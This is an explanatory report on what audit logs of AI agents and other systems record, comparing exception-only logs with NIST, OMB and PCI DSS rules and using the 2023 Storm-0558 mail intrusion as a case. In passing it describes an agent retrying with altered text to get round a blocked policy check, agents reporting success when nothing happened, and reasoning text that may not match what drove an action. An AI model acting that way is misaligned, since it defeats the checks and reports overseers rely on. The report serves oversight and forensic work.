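# What audit logs record of autonomous AI actions, and whether harm can be reconstructed from them

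## What an audit log is for and what reconstruction needs

An audit log is a protected record of selected events in a computer system. An organisation keeps it for a set time so that someone can later establish who did what. Audit logs long predate AI agents. Operating systems, databases and payment systems write them, and security teams, auditors and sometimes courts read them.

Official definitions differ on how much an audit log must record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, lists several in its glossary. Its *audit log* entry includes a broad definition, a chronological record of system activities, and a narrower one, a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events". A short list of refusals would meet the narrower definition. NIST's *audit trail* entry is stricter and requires enough information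 to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result. The telecommunications standards body ATIS defines an *audit trail* as covering both completed and attempted accesses. A log can therefore meet one official definition of an audit log and still contain too little for reconstruction, which means working out afterwards what happened, in what order, under whose authority, with what effect and why.

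### Agents, gates and exceptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. It acts through tools that read files, call outside services or send messages. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

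Some agent systems put a gate between the model and its tools. Nian and colleagues describe one such gate, a firewall called Aegis. It scans the arguments of each tool call and checks them against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it "pending" and sends it to a human reviewer.

A permitted operation is an action that the system's rules allowed and that went ahead without review. A blocked action is an attempted action that a rule or monitor stopped. An escalation is an action or alert that the system passes to a person or a stronger check for a decision. It counts as an escalation whatever the decision, so an email that a supervisor reads and approves is an escalation even though it is sent. A permitted operation may still be one that the rule's author would have strongly opposed. For example, a rule that allows email to anyone on the company's contact list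 allows any email to those people, whatever it says.

Each of these decisions can leave its own entries. *Agentao* (2026), a description of software for running tool-using agents, requires a permission-decision event for every attempted call. A call that the gate allows and the system executes also gets a start event and an event for its completion or failure. A denied call gets only the decision event and a cancelled outcome. Discarding the entries for calls that went through without review leaves an exception-only log, which is an audit log that keeps blocked actions and escalations but omits permitted operations.

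The idea is appealing because most of what a working system does is routine, and engineers already treat operational telemetry in much this way. This telemetry consists of the traces, metrics and debug logs they keep to run a system. They often sample it and soon delete it, and it is usually editable. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, guidance from an open standard for collecting such data, advises that engineers don't need every trace when most requests succeed at normal speed. High-volume systems commonly sample 1% or less of traces, and engineers can add a rule that always keeps those containing an error.

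Such sampling is sound for judging the health of a service, because a small random sample represents the rest. An investigator, though, usually wants one particular run, and a 1% random sample has a 99% chance of omitting it. The extra rule for errors helps only if the harmful run produced one. OpenTelemetry lists regulation that prohibits dropping data among the reasons not to sample. The documentation of ApeiroRA, a reference design for cloud infrastructure, separates audit logs from application logs because audit logs usually have long retention periods and providers must guarantee their completeness. It uses "completeness" to mean guaranteed delivery of the events that someone has already chosen to log, so the guarantee doesn't determine which events are logged.

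### Five decisions about a record

Logging requires an organisation to decide separately whether a system generates an event, whether the audit log captures it, how long to keep it, how to protect it from alteration, and whether anyone reviews it. A poor decision on any one of these can hinder an investigator, even if the others are sound.

Harm can be reconstructed from an audit log only if the system generates records in the first place, which is separate from enforcing access rules. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, documentation for a platform that runs AI agents, explains that audit logging is on by default but that an operator can switch it off for each component. With logging off, the access rules still apply, but the audit log receives nothing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, notes that an organisation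 may want the ability to log every file access, successful or not, but activate it only in specific circumstances because of the load it puts on the system.

An event that the software generates may still never reach the audit log. Particular Software documents a set-up in which a collector receives all the logs from its monitoring product, ServiceControl, and a filter set in a configuration file keeps only the audit categories. Filtering could produce an exception-only log almost by accident. If a system labels refusals as warnings and successes as routine information, a filter that passes only warnings removes every permitted operation.

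In the draft NIST *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) note that some organisations store nearly all their log data for at least a short period in case they need it, but caution that more data is not necessarily better. An older system that logs every auditable event may produce so many entries that it overwrites them too quickly, leaving investigators with less to work from.

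Protection concerns what happens to an entry after it is written. NIST suggests measures such as write-once media and storage on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the audited machine does not also control its records. A stronger technique is the hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents built around such a chain. The paper guarantees the integrity of the events that the recorder receives, but explicitly does not guarantee that it receives all of them.

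Review is the decision people most often confuse with the others. NIST's *Audit Trails*, from an old handbook, distinguishes the trail, which is a series of records, from auditing, which is the review and analysis of a system's controls using information from the trail. A company can store every tool call its agents make and review none of them until a customer complains, then pull the forty relevant entries. NIST asks for a way to support such investigations by searching and condensing audit records on demand without altering their original content or time order.

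One common reason for exception-only logs, which omit permitted operations, is that no one could read every entry in a full log. That is a good reason to show reviewers blocked actions and escalations first, but a much weaker reason to leave everything else unrecorded.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete agent log may contain the full task, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it an attractive target. Bindschaedler and colleagues partly address this with a recorder that can encrypt each event's content under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only those three keys. The operator still holds a master secret that can decrypt the rest, and a court could compel the operator to disclose it.

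### The five questions of a reconstruction

Entries can exist, survive and be genuine, and still lack the details that an investigator needs. What those details are depends on the question.

To establish what happened, an investigator needs an entry for each action that mattered, with enough in it to tell one action from another. NIST lists six things that any audit record should establish: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identities involved. For agents this is a thin minimum. Nian and colleagues give the case of a log that shows an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The auditor knows that the agent touched the database and cannot tell whether it fetched one row or the whole table. (Researchers measure the two failings separately, as the share of actions that appear at all and the share of needed details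 that survive.)

Order matters because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues argue, harm from an agent usually comes from a sequence of actions rather than a single one. Time stamps are enough to establish that order if the clocks agree and the stamps are precise enough. They may not be precise enough when an agent makes several calls at once, so *Agent Flight Recorder* numbers every entry and can tag calls that ran concurrently. Otherwise, a reader might mistake the order in which results arrived for the order of cause and effect. The sequence should also include refusals. In a variant of the office example, the agent tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent retries with altered text and gets a person's approval. An auditor who can see only the database query and the final email cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

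A record of authority should cover which account the agent used, which rule allowed the action, and who set the agent going. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that hands a task to a second, which then calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call and nothing about the first agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends recording the state of the whole chain of delegation at the moment of the call, rather than only the final access token. If a person approved the action, the record should identify that person and preserve what they saw when they approved it. If a rule requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied.

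The effect of an action is what changed as a result, such as a returned value, an altered database row, a reply from an outside service, or an error. Bindschaedler and colleagues specify the observable outcome rather than the agent's interpretation of it, which is sensible because an agent can report success when nothing happened. Some effects occur outside the operator's systems. A mail server can record that it delivered a message, but evidence that the recipient forwarded it would be in someone else's records.

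Researchers disagree about what to log to answer the last question, why the agent acted as it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans that an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out raw reasoning because, they argue, it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and model providers' contracts may forbid logging it. They log the proposed action and the sources the agent had consumed.

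That is probably enough when a malicious instruction hidden in a document caused the harm. It is much less useful when every input was innocent and the agent found a bad course of action by itself. An investigator would then want the transcript, which is the full record of one agent run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Even then, they would need some caution, because the model wrote the reasoning text, which may not match whatever produced the action.

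### Six events, one entry

An invented example shows how well these questions can be answered from an exception-only log. A company's agent is allowed to read customer files and email approved contacts, but not to export customer files to outside storage.

| | Event | Gate's decision | In an exception-only log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee asks the agent to brief an outside consultant on a client | None; this is an instruction | No |
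| 2 | The agent reads the client's customer file | Allow | No |
| 3 | The agent tries to export the file to the consultant's shared folder | Block | Yes |
| 4 | The agent copies the customer data into a draft email | Allow | No |
| 5 | The agent sends the email to the consultant, an approved contact | Allow | No |
| 6 | The mail server confirms delivery | None; this is a result | No |

Some weeks later the client complains that the consultant has its customers' details. Suppose the entry for event 3 is as complete as such an entry can be, with the file, the destination, the time, the agent's account and the rule that stopped the export. The entry answers some of the five questions about the export, which is the one attempt that moved no data, but none about the disclosure itself. It answers the first question in full and the authority question in part, since it gives the account and the rule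 behind the refusal but not the employee who set the task or the rule that let the email through. A single entry can't show the order of events. It correctly records that the export did not go ahead, but anyone who read it alone could wrongly conclude that the client's data was safe. It also doesn't explain why the agent tried to send the data outside the company.

The absence of entries after event 3 is also hard to interpret. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of how much of a run a log covers cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. An exception-only log would be the same whether the agent gave up after the refusal or went on to email the data. If the agent had tried email first, the log would be empty.

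The refusal is still useful because it gives the investigator a file name and a time, and event 5 may appear in the mail server's own records if they are kept long enough. Real systems often have other records like these, and real harms sometimes trigger a rule, so an invented example cannot settle whether investigators can reconstruct how an autonomous system caused harm from a log that keeps only blocked actions and escalations. Answering that requires real cases. The nine that follow come from security, finance, automated driving and AI agent systems, and include the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's evaluation agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same questions apply to each: what did the log keep, what did it omit, and what could investigators establish from it?

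## Security rules and system defaults: which events are logged

Computer security has unusually detailed written rules about which events to log. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, the US government's logging memoranda and the payment card industry's standard all call for logging more than refused operations. The software that organisations install to comply with them often records much less by default. An organisation that never changes the defaults can end up with a log that omits most permitted operations, even though no one there decided to omit them.

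### NIST: choose a subset and justify it

NIST gives no universal list of events. Its control on event logging, AU-2, sets out a procedure and leaves each organisation to fill in the blanks:

1. Identify the types of event that the system is capable of logging.
2. Consult the other parts of the organisation that need audit information.
3. Specify which of those types to log, and how often or in what circumstances.
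4. Explain why the selected types are adequate "to support after-the-fact investigations of incidents".
5. Review the selection at a set interval.

An exception-only log would be hard to justify at step 4. Suppose the company whose agent emailed a client's data to a consultant had followed this procedure. Its software could log file reads, exports, drafts, sent emails and refusals. A manager who selected only refusals would have to write down how someone could use them to investigate a leak, and would probably notice that the log would omit the leak because nothing had refused the transfer.

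AU-2 doesn't require anyone to test the rationale before an incident, which weakens this safeguard. An assessor can easily confirm that a rationale exists, but judging whether it is right is much harder. An organisation could test its rationale by listing the events in a plausible incident, removing those of types it doesn't log, and asking a colleague to work out what happened from the rest.

Most of NIST's examples of event types, such as password changes, the use of administrative privileges and query parameters, are usually permitted operations rather than failures. For logons and access, though, NIST lists only failed attempts, not ordinary successful reads. It adds that organisations should consider logging the separate steps of a transaction that runs across several systems. This suits AI agents well, since a single task may involve calls to half a dozen services.

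A second control, AU-3, covers the content of each entry. It requires six items, including the event's outcome, which NIST explains as an indication of success or failure, along with any results specific to the event. In a log of refusals only, the success-or-failure part would be the same in nearly every entry. NIST also suggests an optional record of which access rule the system applied, which is useful even when the operation was permitted. In the example of the leaked client data, the investigator would learn from this record that the email went out because the consultant was on the approved contact list, and would know which rule to fix. But NIST warns that extra details can mislead readers, make the important entries harder to find or expose personal information.

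The third control, AU-12, requires systems to generate records of the selected events. According to the text on Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the catalogue, the organisation names the components that must be able to generate audit records and the people who may select event types for each component. The records must cover the event types chosen under AU-2 and include the content that AU-3 requires. Without this control, a company could list events in a policy document while its server recorded none of them. Because the control also limits who may change the selection, an investigator can ask who had that power.

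### The US government: from a long list to eleven activities

In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It listed, by category, the events that agencies had to log. The memorandum followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached agencies through tampered updates to widely used network software.

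M-21-31 is no longer in force. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, rescinded it on 22 May 2026 and put a looser set of requirements, M-26-14, in its place. The old list is still good evidence of what the government thought investigators needed after a serious intrusion, and that included a great many permitted operations:

- For operating systems, access to files and other objects, and both successful and failed logons.
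- For firewalls, the connections they permitted as well as those they denied or dropped, with the rule that applied.
- For email servers, the sender, recipients, subject and attachment names of each message.
- For business applications, which financial records each user accessed.
- For databases, the query itself and its status.

According to Young, database queries are worth keeping because investigators can replay them to identify which data an intruder took or inserted. Keeping them would also do much to fix logs that show that an agent called a database but not what it requested. Replaying a query works best if the database hasn't changed much since, because the same query may return different rows a month later.

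If the company with the leaked client data had followed these rules, its log would have recorded that the agent opened the customer file and then sent the consultant a message. The log might not have proved the leak, because the agent pasted the data into the body of the email and the list covers only the subject and attachment names. But an investigator would have known which message to look for.

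Agencies had to keep most categories for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. The main exception was full packet capture, a copy of the raw traffic crossing a network. It was the most detailed record but had the shortest required retention period, 72 hours.

M-21-31 ranked its log categories by how useful they were for detecting threats, which is not quite the same as how useful they were for reconstructing what happened. File access recorded by the operating system was in the top rank, database queries were in the second, and file access and transactions inside applications were in the third. An agency that followed this order would have been fairly late to log some of the best evidence of what an intruder had read.

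Agencies had two years to reach the highest level. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 had missed the deadline. Vought blames some of the requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of log data with no clear use, and calls them neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

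The failure of 20 out of 23 agencies to meet the deadline is evidence against logging everything everywhere, but it doesn't show how many failed because of the volume of permitted operations. The highest level also required software that learns users' normal behaviour and flags departures from it, automated plans for responding to incidents, and special monitoring for some kinds of application. An agency could have recorded every file access and still have missed the deadline because it lacked one of these.

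M-26-14 replaces the list with eleven activities that an agency's logs must support. Agencies must be able to determine which identity performed an operation, which items someone accessed, modified or destroyed, and how much and what type of data an incident affected. The remaining activities mostly concern network addresses, changes to privileges or equipment, and the detection of attacks.

An exception-only log could not support these activities, because refused attempts don't show how much data an intruder took. But the new wording leaves agencies more discretion than the old list did. It has agencies set priorities by risk, and it doesn't specify whether they must record every file read or only reads on important systems. Two agencies could therefore both comply even if only one has the entry an investigator needs.

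The new retention period is shorter, and the memorandum is inconsistent about it. Its baseline requires logs that staff can search immediately for six months and retrieve for a year. Its table of maturity levels requires only three months of searchable logs at level 3, the level every agency must reach. The six-month requirement appears at level 4, which has no deadline.

An agency could meet the level 3 coverage targets with the required logs from only 81% of the equipment associated with a system. Its inventory must include at least 90% of that equipment, and it must have the required logs for at least 90% of what is in the inventory. These percentages count machines and programs, so they don't measure what share of an intruder's actions the logs would record.

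The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, published the technical guidance for M-26-14 in August 2026. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives 18 November 2026 as the deadline for agencies to submit their logging plans. Agencies have until the middle of 2027 to reach level 3. An analyst who spoke to CyberScoop questioned the decision to rescind the old memorandum before the new one was fully in place.

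CISA's guidance addresses reconstruction. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, it warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident, because the data arrives late, lacks key details or has been reduced to a summary that does not withstand an analyst's scrutiny. It also treats the output of AI tools that sort and prioritise alerts as derived data, and advises agencies to preserve the link between that output and the original record. This advice is also relevant to exception-only logs, because an alert is a judgement about earlier events, and nobody can later check that judgement if the organisation has discarded the records of those events.

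### Payment cards: every read of a small body of data

The payment card industry has a stricter but much narrower rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to organisations that handle card data, including shops, banks and payment processors. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, the 2024 version was still current in mid-2026, when the council was inviting comments on it.

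Requirement 10 of the standard lists seven kinds of event that an organisation must log:

- all access to cardholder data by individual users
- every action by anyone with administrative access
- all access to the audit logs
- invalid attempts to gain access
- changes to accounts and credentials, including increases in privilege
- the starting, stopping or pausing of audit logs
- the creation and deletion of system-level objects, such as core program files

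Of the standard's seven categories of events, only invalid attempts are refusals by definition, so a log that recorded only exceptions would miss nearly everything in the other six. For each event, the standard requires the user's identity, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it originated and which data or component it affected.

The council's stated reason for logging all access to card data is that the record can identify compromised or misused accounts. If 400 stolen card numbers turn up for sale, an investigator can search the log for accounts that opened all 400 records, and may find only one or two. Every entry in that search is a successful read, probably by an account authorized to make it. A log limited to failed attempts would not help unless the thief had also made some.

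The standard requires an organisation to record all of this access, but the council's guidance on daily review concentrates on alerts, logs from critical systems, and logs from security tools such as firewalls. Microsoft's compliance guidance quotes the standard's retention rule, which requires at least 12 months of log history, with the most recent three months immediately available.

PCI DSS can be this strict partly because its scope is narrow. It covers card data and the systems around it, and an organisation can reduce the scope further by isolating those systems from the rest of its network. It exempts cardholders' own activity, which would otherwise create a log entry every time they looked at their account. The council also advises organisations to store only essential information in the logs, since the logs are sensitive too.

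The wording fits AI agents awkwardly. The rule on card data refers to access by an "individual user", and the standard's examples are employees, contractors, consultants, vendors and other third parties. The standard also covers application and system accounts when someone with administrative access uses them interactively. An agent that reads card records overnight through a service account does not clearly fit any of these descriptions. The standard's broader objective, to capture all activities affecting card data, suggests that the organisation should log the agent's activity, but an organisation that wanted to save money could read the narrower rule as not requiring this.

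### What systems record before anyone changes the settings

A newly installed system records whatever its developers chose as the default and doesn't automatically follow any of these rules. The defaults vary widely.

Windows divides security events into dozens of subcategories, and an administrator can turn on auditing of successes and failures separately for each. By default, Windows Server records successful and failed logons, and successful changes to user accounts, security groups and the audit policy. It doesn't record file access, whether permitted or refused, unless an administrator turns on file auditing and marks the files or folders to watch.

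SELinux comes much closer to an exception-only log. It is an extension to Linux that labels every process and file, then checks each access against a policy. By default it logs the accesses it denies but not the ones it grants. A policy writer can add an "auditallow" rule to record particular grants, or a "dontaudit" rule to suppress denials that are expected and harmless. M-21-31 likewise lists SELinux's warnings and violations, but it also requires Linux file access logs, which cover granted access to files.

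Administrators can run SELinux in "permissive" mode, in which it logs a denial when an action violates the policy but lets the action go ahead. A field in the log entry indicates the mode. An investigator who missed that field could report that SELinux had stopped an action that in fact succeeded.

Firewalls, which permit or refuse network connections, differ in what they log by default. The firewall built into Windows logs neither dropped packets nor successful connections until someone turns logging on. Once logging is on in a Cisco ASA firewall, an access rule with no logging option of its own produces a message when it denies a packet but not when it permits one. Separate messages can record the connections the firewall sets up.

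Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, takes its instructions through a program called the API server. In its standard form it writes no audit events until the operator supplies an audit policy. The policy assigns one of four levels to each kind of request:

- *None* records nothing.
- *Metadata* records who made the request, when, and what it concerned.
- *Request* adds the content of the request.
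- *RequestResponse* adds the reply.

The logging level can matter as much as whether an event is logged. If someone changes an application's settings, a *Metadata* entry records that the change happened but not what the new settings were.

A Kubernetes policy can select requests by features such as the user, the type of operation and the resource, but not by whether the API server allowed them. An operator who wanted to keep only refusals would have to record permitted requests too and filter them out afterwards. Companies that sell Kubernetes as a managed service set their own policies, so their customers may start with more events logged.

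Cloud providers decide which events to log by default according to whether an action manages a service or uses the data inside it. In AWS CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon's cloud, creating a user account or listing storage areas is a management event, while downloading a file from storage is a data event. CloudTrail keeps a 90-day history of management events without any set-up, including reads, changes and refused calls. Customers have to switch on logging for data events and pay extra for it. If an intruder used a stolen key to list a company's storage areas and then downloaded 10,000 files, the default log would record the listing but none of the downloads.

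Google Cloud logs administrative changes, and customers cannot turn these logs off. It also logs refusals under an organisation's security policies by default, although customers can choose not to store those entries. Its data-access logs, which cover reads of a system's configuration as well as reads and writes of the data itself, are mostly off until a customer enables them. The main exception is the data-analysis service BigQuery. M-21-31 specifically required agencies to enable all three types of log.

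| System | Denials logged by default | Permitted changes logged by default | Permitted reads logged by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | Failed logons, but not refused file access | Accounts, groups and audit policy, but not files | No file reads |
| SELinux | Yes, except those the policy suppresses | No | No |
| Windows firewall | No | No (permitted connections) | No (permitted connections) |
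| Kubernetes, standard form | No | No | No |
| AWS CloudTrail | Management calls, but not data calls | Management calls, but not data calls | Management calls, but not data calls |
| Google Cloud | Refusals under security policies | Administrative changes, but mostly not changes to data | Mostly no, except in BigQuery |

Defaults differ between versions and editions, so an investigator has to check what the particular system was recording at the time. Of the systems in the table, only SELinux logs what it refuses and ignores what it allows. Windows Server and the two cloud services all record some permitted changes. Almost none of the systems record ordinary, successful reads of data by default. NIST's older *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* describes much the same practice in operating systems, which typically log failed events and the most significant successful ones. This practice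 requires someone to decide in advance which successes are significant.

Price can also affect which events are logged. Until Microsoft changed its terms, for example, customers of its mail service needed a more expensive licence to get a record of which messages someone had opened. CISA later announced that Microsoft would provide expanded logs to all federal agencies whatever their licence, switch them on automatically, and raise the default retention period from 90 days to 180. CISA says every technology provider should supply good audit logs without extra charge or configuration.

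### Are refusals the right events to keep?

Logging refusals can warn defenders of an attack before any damage occurs. The PCI Security Standards Council points out that malicious users often make several attempts to get into a system, so a run of failed logins may mean that someone is guessing a password. Logged refusals also help administrators find mistakes in their own rules, since a legitimate program that is repeatedly refused probably needs a permission it doesn't have.

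Records of refusals also take up much less storage. If a hypothetical file server handles a million permitted reads and 50 refusals a day, and each entry takes up a kilobyte, a year of refusals comes to about 18 megabytes and a year of reads to about 365 gigabytes. That is manageable for one server, but a large organisation has thousands of them, and it may also pay a monitoring company for every gigabyte it sends. Records of reads raise privacy concerns too, because they show what each employee looked at and when.

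These reasons for keeping refusals don't justify discarding other records. A refused attempt does no harm by itself, and, as with the leaked client data, investigators can't tell from refusals alone whether someone gave up or got through. If an intruder guesses a password correctly on the 201st attempt, an exception-only log keeps the 200 failed logins and omits the successful one.

Many intruders steal a working password or access key instead of guessing one, and the system treats them as its owner. CISA (2024) gives another reason for keeping good event logs, which is the growing use of "living off the land" techniques, in which attackers use legitimate tools already on the system. An attacker who combines the two may produce very few refusals. Most of their actions will look like an administrator's normal work, so an investigator will need records of permitted operations to see, for example,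 that the administrator's account was used at three in the morning from another country.

Exception-only logs can still help reveal an intrusion, because intruders make mistakes. Someone new to a network doesn't know which folders a stolen account can open, and will probably be refused access to some while exploring. Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a fake file of passwords that no employee has a reason to open, and set an alert for anyone who opens it. Both methods are much less useful for measuring the extent of an intrusion than for discovering it. From a single decoy alert, the company would learn that someone was inside, but not which real files they had read.

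The common default of recording changes but not reads omits the events for which investigators are least likely to have another source. A change often leaves evidence in the system itself. If someone deletes a customer's record, the company can compare the database with last week's backup and see what is missing, even if it can't tell who deleted it. Copying the record normally leaves the database unchanged, so the log entry may be the only evidence of the copying unless the network or the thief's own computer kept some trace.

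A workable compromise, used in PCI DSS, is to log every successful read of the most sensitive data and accept thinner records elsewhere. M-26-14 moves in this direction by directing CISA to emphasise agencies' most valuable and highest-impact systems. The approach depends on the organisation knowing beforehand which data an intruder would want and where it is, which is fairly easy for card numbers but harder when an AI agent has access to a whole company's email and files. The agent also holds valid credentials, because its operator issued them, and its harmful actions may well be ones that every rule allowed.

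## The 2023 Microsoft mail intrusion: one record of permitted reads

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, and Microsoft's mail system treated every read as permitted. Investigators have linked the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. The case is close to a natural experiment in choosing which events to log, because the State Department had a log of ordinary mail reads and few if any of the other victims did.

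### Reads that no rule refused

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft issues a token, a digitally signed pass that a program presents instead of a password. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's keys for signing tokens, so it could make its own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, checked tokens meant that those signed with this key also gave access to the mailboxes of companies and government departments. The Board found that the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account.

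The group used this access selectively. Microsoft identified 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts that the group had entered. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Exchange Online allowed all of this because the tokens passed its checks, so a log of denials would have recorded little or nothing about the thefts. Denials came after the emails had been stolen, when Microsoft revoked the key in late June and the group kept trying to use it. Those failed attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread.

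### How the State Department noticed

Exchange Online writes an audit event called MailItemsAccessed when someone opens or downloads messages in any mail program. In 2023 only customers who paid for a premium audit product could get this event. The State Department had that product through an expensive government licence called G5. Its security staff used the event to list every application that accessed the department's mailboxes and to learn what each one normally did. They then wrote rules to alert them when an application behaved differently. One rule, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts on 16 June, a day after staff first noticed something odd.

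According to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the clue to the intrusion was an application identifier that did not normally appear in the department's mail access records. The agencies knew of no other audit log or event that would have revealed the activity. CISA later reproduced the group's method, apart from the forged token, and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries.

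Detecting the intrusion took experienced analysts as well as the log. The alerts showed activity that could have been normal, and the same rule had raised false alarms before. The State Department's analysts rated this alert as moderate but investigated it, drawing on three years of experience with strange mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed these voluminous records in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

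An exception-only log could have kept the alert, because an alert that goes to an analyst is an escalation. But State's software could raise the alert only because it had permitted reads to examine, and its baseline came from months or years of earlier reads. If State had kept the alert and thrown away the reads, it would have known that an unfamiliar application had accessed certain mailboxes, but not which messages it had taken.

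### What the other victims could not find out

On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim. Microsoft initially said the group had taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. It switched on premium logging for Commerce, which recorded reads only from that moment. Microsoft said it could not supply earlier records of reads because it had never collected them for a customer without the licence. Commerce received part of its general audit log and a list of network addresses to search for, which let it confirm the intrusion and establish some dates but not fully assess the damage.

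The British victims' logs also lacked the event. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, and the number of emails the group took from British organisations is unknown. Officials resorted to asking the most sensitive victims what their mailboxes might have contained.

Microsoft evidently knew more than its customers did. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains that Microsoft identified victims by looking for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it had no such records for Commerce. The Board mentions additional logs that Microsoft's teams used to monitor hackers, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, most victims had to rely on Microsoft's account of what had happened in their mailboxes.

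State's record also had limits. Investigators found one of the thirteen State accounts in the Board's timeline only when they examined a copy of the disk from a server the intruders had rented. The intrusion's start date is uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because that date reflected a standard 30-day retention period for logs. Logs examined in mid-June would therefore go back only to mid-May.

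### Counting the exposed messages

An investigator who has the event next counts what the intruder could have read. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access. A "bind" is access to an individual message, for example through a web browser, and the log records which message it was. A "sync" is a bulk download by the desktop version of Outlook, and the log records only the folder, because logging every message separately would create an enormous number of records.

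Exchange Online also condenses what it records. It combines binds in a two-minute interval into one record, with a list of message identifiers and a total. It drops the duplicate if someone opens the same message again within an hour, unless a detail such as the network address or session has changed. The table applies these rules to an invented intruder in a mailbox with 8,000 messages in its inbox.

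| What the intruder does | What the log holds | What an investigator can count |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 40 messages in a browser within one two-minute interval | One record with 40 identifiers | 40 messages, although there is only one record |
| Opens ten of them again 20 minutes later in the same session | Nothing new | Still 40, with no sign of the second look |
| Opens the same ten from another network address | A second record with ten identifiers | 40 different messages, although the two totals add up to 50 |
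| Downloads the inbox to desktop Outlook | One record naming the inbox | All 8,000, as a cautious maximum |
| Opens more messages in a browser after the mailbox passes the volume limit | Nothing for 24 hours | No reliable number, so the whole mailbox counts as exposed |

The volume limit in the last row is the most serious gap. In 2024, Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* put the threshold at more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours. Once a mailbox passed it, Exchange Online stopped recording binds there for the next 24 hours but still recorded syncs. The limit applied to records rather than messages, so an intruder who opened hundreds of messages in a two-minute burst would use up very little of it. Reading by a busy mailbox owner would also use up the limit.

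A field in the log marked when the limit had taken effect, so the loss was at least visible. Microsoft said the limit affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes, and CISA points out that hitting it could therefore itself be a sign of misuse.

It is unclear whether the limit still applies. Microsoft no longer mentions it in the 2026 version of the page, but *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), a guide from the security company NVISO, still tells investigators to check for it first.

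Most of the other simplifications make the count too high. Exchange Online records access even when nothing indicates that anyone read the message, and when a folder is downloaded, it counts every message in the folder. An overestimate is tolerable for a company deciding whom to notify, but less useful to a government trying to work out what a foreign intelligence service learned before a negotiation. Storm-0558 used the web version of Outlook, for which the log identifies individual messages, so State was better placed to work this out than the victim of a bulk download would be.

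The count also depends on separating the intruder's reads from the owner's, since both appear under the same account. In a mock case based on past investigations, NVISO found bulk downloads by two different versions of Outlook. The version number went down and then up again, which would not normally happen on a single, regularly updated computer. NVISO matched one version to a suspicious login and treated the four folders that version had downloaded as compromised. Microsoft more cautiously advises investigators to assume in such a case that the intruder has the entire mailbox. Hudak (2024) warns in *MailItemsAccessed Woes* that establishing what an attacker accessed, one of the most common goals in these investigations, is not easy.

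A record of permitted reads, unlike a log of refusals, can also help show that a message was not opened. Microsoft said the event was meant to help a customer show that a particular message had not been compromised. A US hospital may have to report a breach of patient data unless it can prove that the data was not exposed. If the log is complete for the period and doesn't list a message, the hospital has good evidence that the intruder never opened it.

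### From a paid extra to a default

Microsoft had treated the event as a premium product almost from the start. Office 365 for IT Pros, a guide to Microsoft's business software, reported at the time that Microsoft had launched the event, withdrawn it within months and then put it in a paid audit tier. The guide later called the event the first in Microsoft's attempt to "monetize auditing".

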